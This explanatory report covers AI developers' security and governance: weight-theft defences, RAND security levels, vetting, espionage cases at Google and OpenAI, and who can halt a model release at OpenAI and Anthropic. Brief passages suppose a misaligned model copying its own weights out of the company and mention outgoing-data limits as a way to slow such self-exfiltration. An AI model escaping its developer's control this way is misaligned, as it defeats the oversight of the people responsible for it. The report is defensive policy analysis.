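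Limiting outgoing data is less effective when a model has heavy public use. If a million people receive answers at once, each at 100 tokens per second and about four bytes per token, the text alone comes to 3.2 gigabits per second. A limit of one megabit per second would make the service impossible, and a limit high enough for the service leaves plenty of room for theft. An intruder who could disguise stolen weights as 1% of that traffic would have the whole two-terabyte model in less than six days. The company would have to inspect what it sends out as well as count it, and there are many ways to hide data in ordinary text.

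The number of copies also matters. A thief who had broken into ten enclaves holding the same model could take a tenth of the file from each and finish in under 19 days. The limit also depends on guards and searches at the door, because a two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket.

The limit also hinders legitimate work. When several data centres train a single model together, they must repeatedly exchange updates that can be about as large as the model itself. On a one-megabit connection, a single two-terabyte exchange would take 185 days. Thiergart and colleagues would require companies to carry anything too large for the connection on encrypted drives, and they concede that this may rule out training across distant sites. As a speculative alternative, they mention sending updates by courier once a day. A developer that can fit its training into one very large data centre loses little, but one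 that has spread its chips around the country would have to redesign its training methods or its data centres.

A tight limit on outgoing data does very little to protect research secrets, because a megabyte of code could still leave in eight seconds. But it could slow down a misaligned model that tried to send its own weights elsewhere. The draft treats such a model as a kind of insider threat and notes that defences against spies would also largely work against it, but the first version contains no measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI.

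### Where the companies stand

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. At that level a company should withstand most criminals but not a capable state. Daily Sabah, which carried a Reuters summary, attributed the ratings to two people familiar with the matter and noted that Reuters could not verify them. Ynet added that the report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen a model.

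Gupta quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, as saying that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", a lower assessment than the ratings. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said that the companies could do a lot more and that someone should require them to.

Neither company disputed the rating in its reported reply. Anthropic told the newspaper that defence against advanced state-backed attackers was a national security matter that required more investment and cooperation with the government. OpenAI said that model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

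The evidence about Anthropic comes from the company itself as well as from anonymous sources. According to Gupta, the company acknowledged in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced methods. It added that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level. RAND designed SL3 partly to stop insiders, so the admission is consistent with a rating at or slightly below SL3. There is less public evidence for OpenAI's rating.

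The August report also disclosed that Anthropic's after-the-fact checks of internal AI use did not cover all employees or all activity on sensitive computing clusters. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which reviews the report from a security standpoint, highlights this gap. An intruder who got into an unmonitored part of a cluster would have more time to work unseen. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised Anthropic for publishing so much but was not convinced that it could reliably stop future models from copying themselves out. He notes that the report covers events only up to 15 July and so does not reflect Anthropic's work in the autumn.

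A person can also misuse a model without stealing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at outside firms exploited a flaw in 2026 to get a key that let their software use Anthropic's models. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for roughly two weeks. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, and a limit on outgoing data would not have stopped the contractors, because they only needed the model's answers.

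The Financial Times ratings do not cover Google, Meta or xAI. Anthropic's remark that no leading developer had reached the necessary level implicitly includes them, but it is a competitor's opinion. Former security chiefs of Google DeepMind and Google Cloud contributed to the SL5 draft, which indicates expertise among people who have left but is little evidence of the quality of either organisation's current defences.

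Meta has published the weights of many of its models, as have Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. RAND's researchers note that once a model is public, there is no benefit in guarding particular copies of it. But these companies may still have stronger unreleased models, which need as much protection as OpenAI's. A Chinese developer with weak security could lose its best model to criminals or to another state's spies.

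### What better security costs

Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer accepting a delay to improve security. In a post of 30 November 2026, which Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces, Amodei wrote that the company had "delayed pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks". Pretraining is the long first stage of training. He said the delay was meant to improve both security and alignment, so security accounts for only part of it.

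Training will now start in January instead of November. Mathur reports that Amodei called the delay a precaution and denied that any incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted it. Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments. It has also begun to replace outside suppliers' software with its own, which its Claude models help to write. This gives attackers fewer chances to tamper with a supplier's code, but Anthropic must find all the mistakes in the new code itself.

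The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. Amodei said the total was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry, which suggests that other developers have similar numbers of issues and that some may not have fixed theirs.

Security and safety work draws heavily on staff who would otherwise be building or improving products. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* reports that from early April Anthropic assigned staff, including about 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy. Later it moved dozens of technical staff into alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and by the end of November it was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Amodei conceded that holding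 back models had caused "costly delays", as TVN24's *Anthropic wstrzymuje premiery nowych modeli AI* reports.

Anthropic should not be expected to reach SL4 or SL5 in six weeks. The SL5 draft describes buildings and chips that take years to build, and *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that SL5 could need five years of research and development. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. This commitment is stronger than a fixed date, but the company itself will judge whether the progress is enough.

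Six weeks is a substantial delay in this industry. Mathur reports Amodei's view that only a few months often separate the leading American companies. After those six weeks, stronger security still causes small daily delays, which matter to a company that iterates quickly. Researchers wait for approval to run new code, cannot easily work from home on the most sensitive systems, and may have to ask a colleague for a result they could once have looked up.

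But a theft could set back a developer's lead by much more than a six-week delay would. Suppose a developer is nine months ahead of a foreign rival, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. Six weeks is about 15% of nine months so, counting only the lead, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of theft by more than about 15 percentage points. That is a lot to expect from six weeks' work, and a company that considered only its lead might reasonably decide against the delay.

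That calculation leaves out the people outside the company whom a stolen model could harm. Because the company would bear only part of their losses, a delay it considers too expensive may still be worthwhile for everyone else.

The strongest reason to doubt the benefit of protecting weights is distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Qubit reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million such interactions between May and July 2026 to actors linked to Alibaba. Secure storage doesn't prevent this, because the rival gets the answers through the same service that customers use. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*, Amodei says distillation can bring China's models within a few months of America's but cannot make them equal. If that gap were three months, stealing the weights would gain the rival only three months.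 A six-week delay for security would then have to cut the chance of theft by 46 percentage points to save as much time as it lost.

Distillation, however, works only on a model that a rival can query, and the developer can block suspicious accounts once it detects them. Stolen weights would give the thief all of the model's abilities, including those the developer had trained it to refuse to use. Weight security matters most for models kept for internal use, because rivals cannot copy them through distillation.

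Weight security also matters for the argument developers give for moving fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt to AI development, partly because he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A lead over such a state is worth little if its spies can copy the leading model. A developer that speeds up while its defences remain at SL3 may improve the rival state's position as well as its own.

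The SL5 Task Force proposes that developers construct suitable buildings and order suitable chips now, but put off the daily restrictions until a model is dangerous enough to need full protection. They should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. This avoids years of slow research on models that may not justify it. The weakness is that a developer might decide too late. If it waited until tests revealed a dangerous ability, the weights would already be on less secure machines, and a thief would have up to six months to take them. To prevent this, the developer would need to decide before training the model, or be willing to postpone training until the new defences were ready.

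## Vetting staff and keeping research secret

Stealing a frontier model's weights lets a thief run that model, but learning how the developer trained it may let the thief build better ones. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, extends RAND's work on weights to this knowledge. It defines "algorithmic insights" as the techniques and know-how that make AI systems stronger or cheaper, such as a new neural network design, a way of cleaning training data or a trick for running a model on fewer chips.

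Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who stole a year's worth of ideas would need roughly a third as much computing power to reach the same performance. The rival would still need chips, data and good engineers, so these secrets are worth most to a well-funded competitor or a state.

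### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but a training method exists in code, design documents, chat messages, slides and the memories of everyone who worked on it. A limit on outgoing data does little to protect the method, since a researcher can memorize it.

The most valuable ideas can be simple. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of the network design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Other secrets are larger, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. Some are barely secret, because outsiders can infer them from a model's answers or speed.

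The RAND team consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal insights, 38 of them carried over from its study of weights. The six additions include bugging a room, reading over someone's shoulder, questioning former employees and drawing secrets out of a researcher in friendly conversation. The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former staff. They worried most about people, including employees who reveal secrets unintentionally. The panel consisted mostly of security specialists, with only one participant listed under AI research, so its judgement of the threats is better grounded than its judgement of how the defences would affect researchers.

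### RAND's five levels for research secrets

RAND's main defence is compartmentation, giving each person access only to the information they need for their work. The report follows an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and wants to know how another team's secret training recipe responds to different mixtures of data. The five levels correspond to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights, and each level includes the measures from those below it.

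| Level | Main additions | How Dr Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-disclosure agreements that cover research, and software that detects intruders | She opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe |
| 2 | Encrypted devices, access by role, security training, exit procedures and protection for whistleblowers | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary |
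| 3 | Codenamed compartments, secrecy labels, screening of new staff, monitoring for unusual behaviour, and no personal devices for research | A member of the other compartment writes a summary that leaves out the recipe, and the system logs the transfer |
| 4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, isolated networks, travel rules, review of publications and searches at exits | Two people approve the transfer, and her copy carries a mark that identifies her |
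| 5 | Staff confined to one top compartment, no remote work, government-style clearances and possibly housing on site | She does not know who works in the other compartment, so an administrator passes on her request and the summary arrives on a guarded drive |

Level 2 relies on managers' restraint, while software enforces the boundaries at level 3. At level 4, a hacker who controls every machine in Dr Chen's compartment cannot read the recipe, because the other compartment uses different keys.

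Suppose a developer divides a training method among four compartments, and a spy agency has an independent 30% chance of recruiting someone in each. The agency has less than a 1% chance of getting all four parts (0.3⁴), but about a 76% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.7⁴). Compartmentation works well when one part is of little use without the others. It gives much less protection to short ideas that are valuable by themselves, so the developer must depend on telling few people about them and choosing those people well.

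Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already have many of the measures at levels 1 and 2. They compare level 3 to what security-conscious defence contractors do. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company works and might require government help.

### Vetting and the two-person rule

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access at level 1 to custody of the model weights at level 5. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company checks the answers against private sources it may lawfully use. At levels 4 and 5, investigators also interview the employee and the employee's references. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5.

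Monitoring increases from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits to close observation of everything a custodian does on the most restricted systems. Staff at the first two levels sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept monitoring. At level 3, staff must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Staff at level 4 must give notice of travel, and custodians at level 5 accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

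Two authorised people must approve any critical operation on a protected model or its encryption keys. Splitting a key between two people lets the system enforce this, since neither half works alone. For operations on weights, at least one approver must be a level 5 custodian. Two authorised people must also be present in rooms that hold protected systems, and anyone below level 5 needs an escort there.

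The rule is stronger if employees cannot choose who approves their requests. Suppose a spy agency has recruited two of a company's 30 custodians. The two can defeat the rule if they can approve each other's requests. If the system picks the approver at random from the other 29 custodians, a request from one spy has a 28 in 29 chance of going to an honest colleague, though that colleague still has to read it before approving it.

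Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited". A company cannot obtain US security clearances for its staff on its own because a government agency must sponsor each applicant, as RAND explains. The SL5 draft also leaves open how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard and how much monitoring is feasible under California and Illinois privacy laws.

California's law on background reports is a particular obstacle to vetting, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. If an employer hires an outside investigator, the candidate may ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, since they can't show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists help with vetting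 among the services that agencies may offer AI companies. The government could keep the sensitive evidence and send the company only a recommendation, but the employee would find that recommendation hard to contest.

Government vetting has limits too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite Robert Hanssen, who spied for money, and Ana Montes, who spied out of conviction. Both were Americans with government clearances.

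### How nuclear plants decide who may enter

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2009 access rule, section 73.56 of its regulations, covers people who enter the protected parts of a power plant without an escort. The operator confirms an applicant's identity and checks their past jobs, credit history, criminal record and reputation. The applicant takes a psychological test, and a psychologist or psychiatrist interviews anyone whose results cause concern. Workers must report their own arrests and any colleagues whose behaviour suggests a danger. The operator repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, or every three for the most sensitive jobs.

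Separate fitness-for-duty rules require drug and alcohol testing. The number of random tests each year must equal at least half the number of covered workers. The rules also limit working hours in jobs important to safety.

Nuclear operators send applicants' fingerprints through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to the FBI, which returns their criminal histories. AI developers lack this access. A similar arrangement for them would need a legal basis but would not require a full security clearance for every engineer.

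The comparison is weaker for research secrets. A saboteur usually has to reach a reactor's equipment, whereas a researcher can reveal a training method in conversation. Drug tests do little to find spies. Behavioural observation is more relevant because it can reveal changes after hiring. The nuclear rule also entitles a person to an independent review if the operator refuses them access, and AI developers could offer the same review without needing permission.

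### A theft at Google and a recorder at OpenAI

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, according to a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV. Google had hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centres.

HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies* reports that the 2024 indictment alleged Ding uploaded more than 500 files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Less than a month after the uploads began, a Chinese company recruited him as its chief technology officer. He later founded a second company while still employed at Google. A colleague scanned Ding's access badge to make it look as if he was in the office when he was in China.

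ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* adds that he allegedly copied material into a note-taking app and converted it to PDFs before uploading it. Google confronted him in December 2023 after noticing further uploads. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work and had no plans to leave, then booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned.

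A background check in 2019 could not have found a job offer made in 2022. Repeated screening and a duty to report outside work would have had a better chance of finding it, though a dishonest employee can lie about both. RAND's level 3 includes software that monitors for unusual copying. At level 4, the operating system also tracks text copied from a secret file into a new one, and fingerprint or face scans make badges harder to lend. Google called the theft an isolated incident and said it had strict safeguards.

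The second case, at OpenAI, has led to a charge but no conviction. On 30 September 2026, security staff found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October.

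Prosecutors allege that the engineer used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms and executives' whereabouts, and that a chatbot account linked to his spouse contained questions about building and hiding recorders. According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, cameras allegedly showed him checking behind the television on 5 October, after the company had found the first recorder. Staff found a similar one that day in a bag he had left unattended.

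According to a court filing described by NDTV, Alfozan was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who tried to recruit him for an AI venture, and used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The authorities have not established that any foreign government took part, and his lawyer denies foreign involvement. The charge carries up to five years in prison.

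The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had no indication the arrested employee had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. That is more reassuring about the weights than about research, because a recorder in that room could capture plans and technical ideas without anyone opening a file. About ten weeks earlier, RAND had listed hidden recorders in conference rooms as a threat. It had also warned that an AI assistant with broad access can show employees information they could not open themselves. A developer should give such an assistant only the permissions of the person using it, and keep a record of the questions people ask it.

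### Years of warnings at OpenAI

Five people familiar with OpenAI's security told Reuters that staff had raised concerns with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

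The main complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The volume of code may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly. Three people also said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments in which researchers test new models.

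In 2023 a hacker took details of GPT-4 from OpenAI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, afterwards gave some board members a memo he titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels (group chats) open to the whole company. But if those channels contained details of its leading model, the company had shared that information too widely.

An OpenAI spokesperson said in response to NDTV's report that the company was among the most targeted organisations in the world and invested heavily in security. The company said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, that its main repository contains neither the weights nor critical details of its models, and that it now reviews internal tools regularly. According to one of Reuters' sources, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's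 production engineers to security work in August. The former and current staff are anonymous and may be describing practices that OpenAI has since changed, but an intrusion that summer supports part of their account.

In July, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. From there they reached internal systems, including the main repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. An outsider who takes over an employee's account can see whatever that employee can see, so limiting each employee's access reduces the damage that hackers can do, as well as disloyal staff.

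In late October, a startup called Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic's spokesperson said the data accessed included business contacts and basic user account records. It is unclear from these statements how much research the intruders saw.

### What secrecy costs researchers

RAND's experts largely agreed that strong protection against capable states was necessary and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefit was worth the lost productivity. The summary Dr Chen receives may answer her question but omit the detail that would have led her to a better question. People who check a model for misalignment have a more serious problem, since they may need to know exactly how several teams trained it, and RAND's level 5 would keep staff in the top compartments from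 working across them.

A developer can reduce this burden by protecting fewer things. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. It could save the stricter rules for ideas that would give a rival a long advantage or make weapons easier to build, and relax them once others have found the same idea. A few safety researchers could have access to every compartment, under the closest monitoring. They would be attractive targets for spies, but without them, perhaps nobody outside the leadership would understand the whole system.

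### Suspicion of foreign staff

Companies would lose a lot by excluding foreigners from sensitive work, even though the Google and OpenAI cases both involve foreign nationals. Just Security cites an estimate that, as of July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two Anthropic models, and the company had to cut off its own foreign employees' access until the government lifted the order on 30 June. RAND's level 5 could have a similar effect, because it limits certain insights to people cleared by a single country.

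Broad suspicion is also inaccurate. In a company with 3,000 employees, three of them spies, a monitoring system that catches 90% of spies and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 30 innocent people and two or three spies. If investigators then treat a foreign passport as evidence of guilt, most of the harm will fall on innocent foreigners, and an American spy will more easily escape notice.

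Just Security proposes vetting staff according to what they can access. Most would need only basic checks. Those who use unreleased models or test them for weapons knowledge would face questions about travel, money and continuing contacts abroad, and the few who could move model weights would face the most scrutiny. Companies that handle export-controlled technology have used such plans for decades. Even with such a plan, US rules may require a licence for some work, and Chinese nationals may find one very hard to get.

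### Protecting people who report problems

The tools that catch spies can also expose whistleblowers. At RAND's level 4, the company reviews publications, monitors some communications and gives people slightly different versions of a document so that it can trace a leak. An engineer who gave a regulator a marked copy as evidence that a model was dangerous could reveal their own identity. When research is compartmentalized, an employee may also see a worrying result without knowing whether another team has already dealt with it.

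RAND introduces protected reporting at level 2, before most of these controls. That order is sensible, but a reporting channel helps little if it leads only to managers who have already dismissed the concern, as some OpenAI staff believed theirs had. A developer could name people outside the chain of command who may see material from any compartment, and state in every non-disclosure agreement that employees may report to them. It could also bar the security team from using document marks to identify anyone who does. Employees would still need legal protection if the company broke those promises.

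## Boards, trusts and the power to stop a company

An employee's warning about a dangerous model is useful only if it reaches someone who can stop the project. In most companies the board of directors has that power. Shareholders elect the directors, and the directors hire and fire the chief executive, who runs the business with the other officers. Boards normally decide by majority vote. Shareholders who dislike a decision can rarely reverse it themselves, but they can elect different directors.

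A shareholder's voting power need not match their ownership. Suppose a founder holds a tenth of a company's shares, and each of the founder's shares carries ten votes while every other share carries one. The founder then has 100 votes for every 90 that other people hold, and can choose the whole board.

In either case, the people who choose the directors profit when the company grows but would bear only part of the harm from an AI disaster. They might soon replace directors who gave up several billion dollars to protect strangers.

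Delaware, where many US companies are registered, offers a partial remedy called a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose written into its charter. But shareholders still normally elect the directors, so a cautious board may sacrifice profit, but shareholders who object can replace it. Anthropic started with this legal form and then added a trust, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains, while OpenAI put a nonprofit in charge.

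### OpenAI's board fires its chief executive

In 2023 OpenAI's directors ran a nonprofit that controlled a commercial subsidiary. Investors bought stakes in the subsidiary but did not choose the directors, who had no duty to increase profits. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had helped design this structure, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*.

On 17 November 2023 the board fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the legal power to do this, and investors could not vote to reverse it. But Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, pressed for his return, as did venture capitalists and the staff, many of whom held valuable equity. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. If they had gone, the board would have controlled a company with almost no staff. Altman returned within five days,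 and most of the directors who had removed him left.

An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, had prompted the decision (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). People still dispute the motives. Former directors have since testified that Altman misled them (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

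If the review is right, the crisis is good evidence about how much power a board has, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a board tried to hold back a dangerous model. Employees might accept a delay to one product more readily than the sudden loss of their chief executive, particularly if the board could show them alarming test results. In its 2023 announcement, the board complained about the chief executive's candour and gave employees little else to weigh against the value of their shares.

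### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it. Under a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, regardless of the size of its stake.

The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee. Stokel-Walker reports that the committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. The power to halt a release is more precise than the 2023 board's power to fire Altman, because the committee can stop a model it is worried about without removing the chief executive.

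However, Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal advisory group has assessed it. The committee's power is therefore useful only if its members learn of a problem in time and are willing to step in and overrule him.

The foundation's independence is also limited. When it set up the commercial company's new board, it gave seats to all of its own directors except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. In September 2026 the foundation added the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who attends the commercial board's meetings but cannot vote. The directors who sit on both boards must oversee a business they also help to direct. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But she thought the settlement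 was stronger than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for investors in October, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | Ordinary shareholder matters, one vote per share | Yes |
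| N | Mainly business partners | Almost nothing | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven founders | Ordinary shareholder matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It can choose four of the seven directors. It does not run the company or set its strategy, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot directly dismiss Amodei, the chief executive. It would have to appoint directors willing to do so.

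The founders control elections for the other three seats. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to vote the single Class F share, and a majority usually decides, so Amodei cannot control it alone. The share keeps its 50.1% of the vote however many new Class A shares the company sells. The founders also own ordinary shares, which give each about 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven voted the same way, their ordinary shares and the Class F share would together give them about 61%.

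If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes are generally cast in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Qubit. The founders could deadlock if one of them left and the remaining six divided three to three. If 70% of the Class A votes then backed a proposal, 70% of the Class F votes would also go to it, and outside investors could decide the result.

If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, the company takes back the founders' share without payment after a further 450 days. Class A holders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so investors could not replace all of their directors at once.

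The trust can use its majority only if it fills its seats. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board. One of those directors, Jay Kreps, stepped down in May. After Kreps left, Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, counted three directors from the trust and three elected by shareholders. One seat was still empty in late September, according to Infobae's *Los fundadores de Anthropic piden quedarse con el 50% del voto* (2026).

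Kingston also found only three trustees in mid-2026: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, Richard Fontaine, a foreign policy specialist, and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. He thought they would understand foreign policy and economic disruption better than the danger of losing control of an AI. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, similarly criticizes the trust as a good-governance body and not an AI safety body. The trustees could partly make up for this by choosing directors with the expertise they lack. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan at least knows an industry in which a company must convince a regulator that a product is safe before selling it.

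### Companies with no separate guardian

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and no foundation or trust chooses Alphabet's directors. Meta has no such body either, and Mark Zuckerberg controls the company through shares with extra votes. xAI now belongs to SpaceX (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic files for IPO*), whose share listing concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands.

A founder with this much control could halt a dangerous project in a day, and investors could not remove him for it. But nobody inside the company could make him halt one, so the safety of the arrangement depends almost entirely on his judgement.

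Investors sometimes want more caution than the founder does, so freedom from investors does not always make a company more careful. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety. For years the company had resisted activist shareholders who tried to raise them at its annual meetings. Anthropic's founders are similarly protected from shareholders, although seven people share that protection and the trust chooses most of the board.

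### A dispute over a profitable model

Suppose Anthropic has trained a model that would earn several billion dollars a year. The four directors chosen by the trust want to withhold it. Amodei and the other two directors want to release it, and so do the remaining founders and most investors.

Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say over a release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule giving that decision to the board. Under ordinary company law a board can overrule its managers, so a vote of four to three should be enough, unless this is one of the decisions for which Anthropic requires a larger majority. If Amodei refused to comply, the same four directors could normally dismiss him.

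The founders could use their 50.1% to replace any of the other three directors, but that would not change the result. Only the trustees could remove the four, so the founders would first try to persuade the trustees. The trustees might agree that the four directors had made a mistake, or they might support the directors and wait.

The founders' remaining option would be to overrule the trust itself. thezvi reads the filing as letting them do so if the employees vote with them. Employees' votes on such matters depend mostly on how many shares they have pledged to charity. In 2023 OpenAI's staff defeated their board by threatening to resign. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat and would also have a formal vote. The four directors would therefore need to win over enough employees to keep the founders from getting the employees' support.

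Outside investors would have little voting power, but they could influence the company through funding. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic might miss those targets if it withheld its best product. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could survive a delay. A long delay would be harder, because it has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years and cannot cancel most of those contracts.

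If the founders wanted to withhold the model and only the investors objected, the investors would almost certainly lose. They could sell their shares but could not elect a board that would release the model.

At OpenAI, the same dispute would probably begin with Altman approving the release. The safety committee could then order a halt, and neither he nor the investors could outvote it. If the commercial company's directors wanted to withhold the model, they could overrule Altman or dismiss him, as their predecessors did. Investors could not vote those directors out, because only the foundation appoints and removes them.

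Investors and managers would instead have to persuade the foundation's directors, who are not accountable to investors. Most of them also sit on the commercial board. The foundation's directors could replace colleagues at the commercial company who insisted on a halt. How easily they could replace the members of the safety committee matters as much as the committee's formal powers, because a determined majority might end the dispute by appointing more agreeable members. Staff could again threaten to leave.

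On paper, OpenAI's committee has the clearer power to stop a release, while Anthropic's trust is better protected from financial temptation. At both companies, a halt would be hard to sustain if the chief executive, the staff and the main investors all opposed it.

### Whether guardians do too little or too much

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School use the term "mission guardians" for self-appointed people who can override investors for the sake of a company's mission. Critics usually complain that such people will do too little. They gain nothing by being strict, and they face constant pressure from founders, investors and employees who own shares.

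Fried and Reiter accept this, but argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a summary carried by EIN Presswire, that guardians may also do too much. Because nobody can hold them to account, they may take a drastic step that hurts both investors and the mission.

The main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream company in 2000, it agreed to a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 these directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Customers organised counterboycotts and several US states sold their Unilever holdings. Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week, and the company lost $20–26 billion in market value in the following months. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream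 in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice-cream business.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The 2023 board nearly destroyed the investors' stakes, Altman returned with a more sympathetic board, and researchers with a reputation for caution, including Ilya Sutskever, eventually left to found competitors. Fried thinks the 2025 reorganisation did little to prevent a repeat, because the foundation's directors have about as much freedom as the old board had. He does not expect the current directors to act rashly, but he thinks their successors might.

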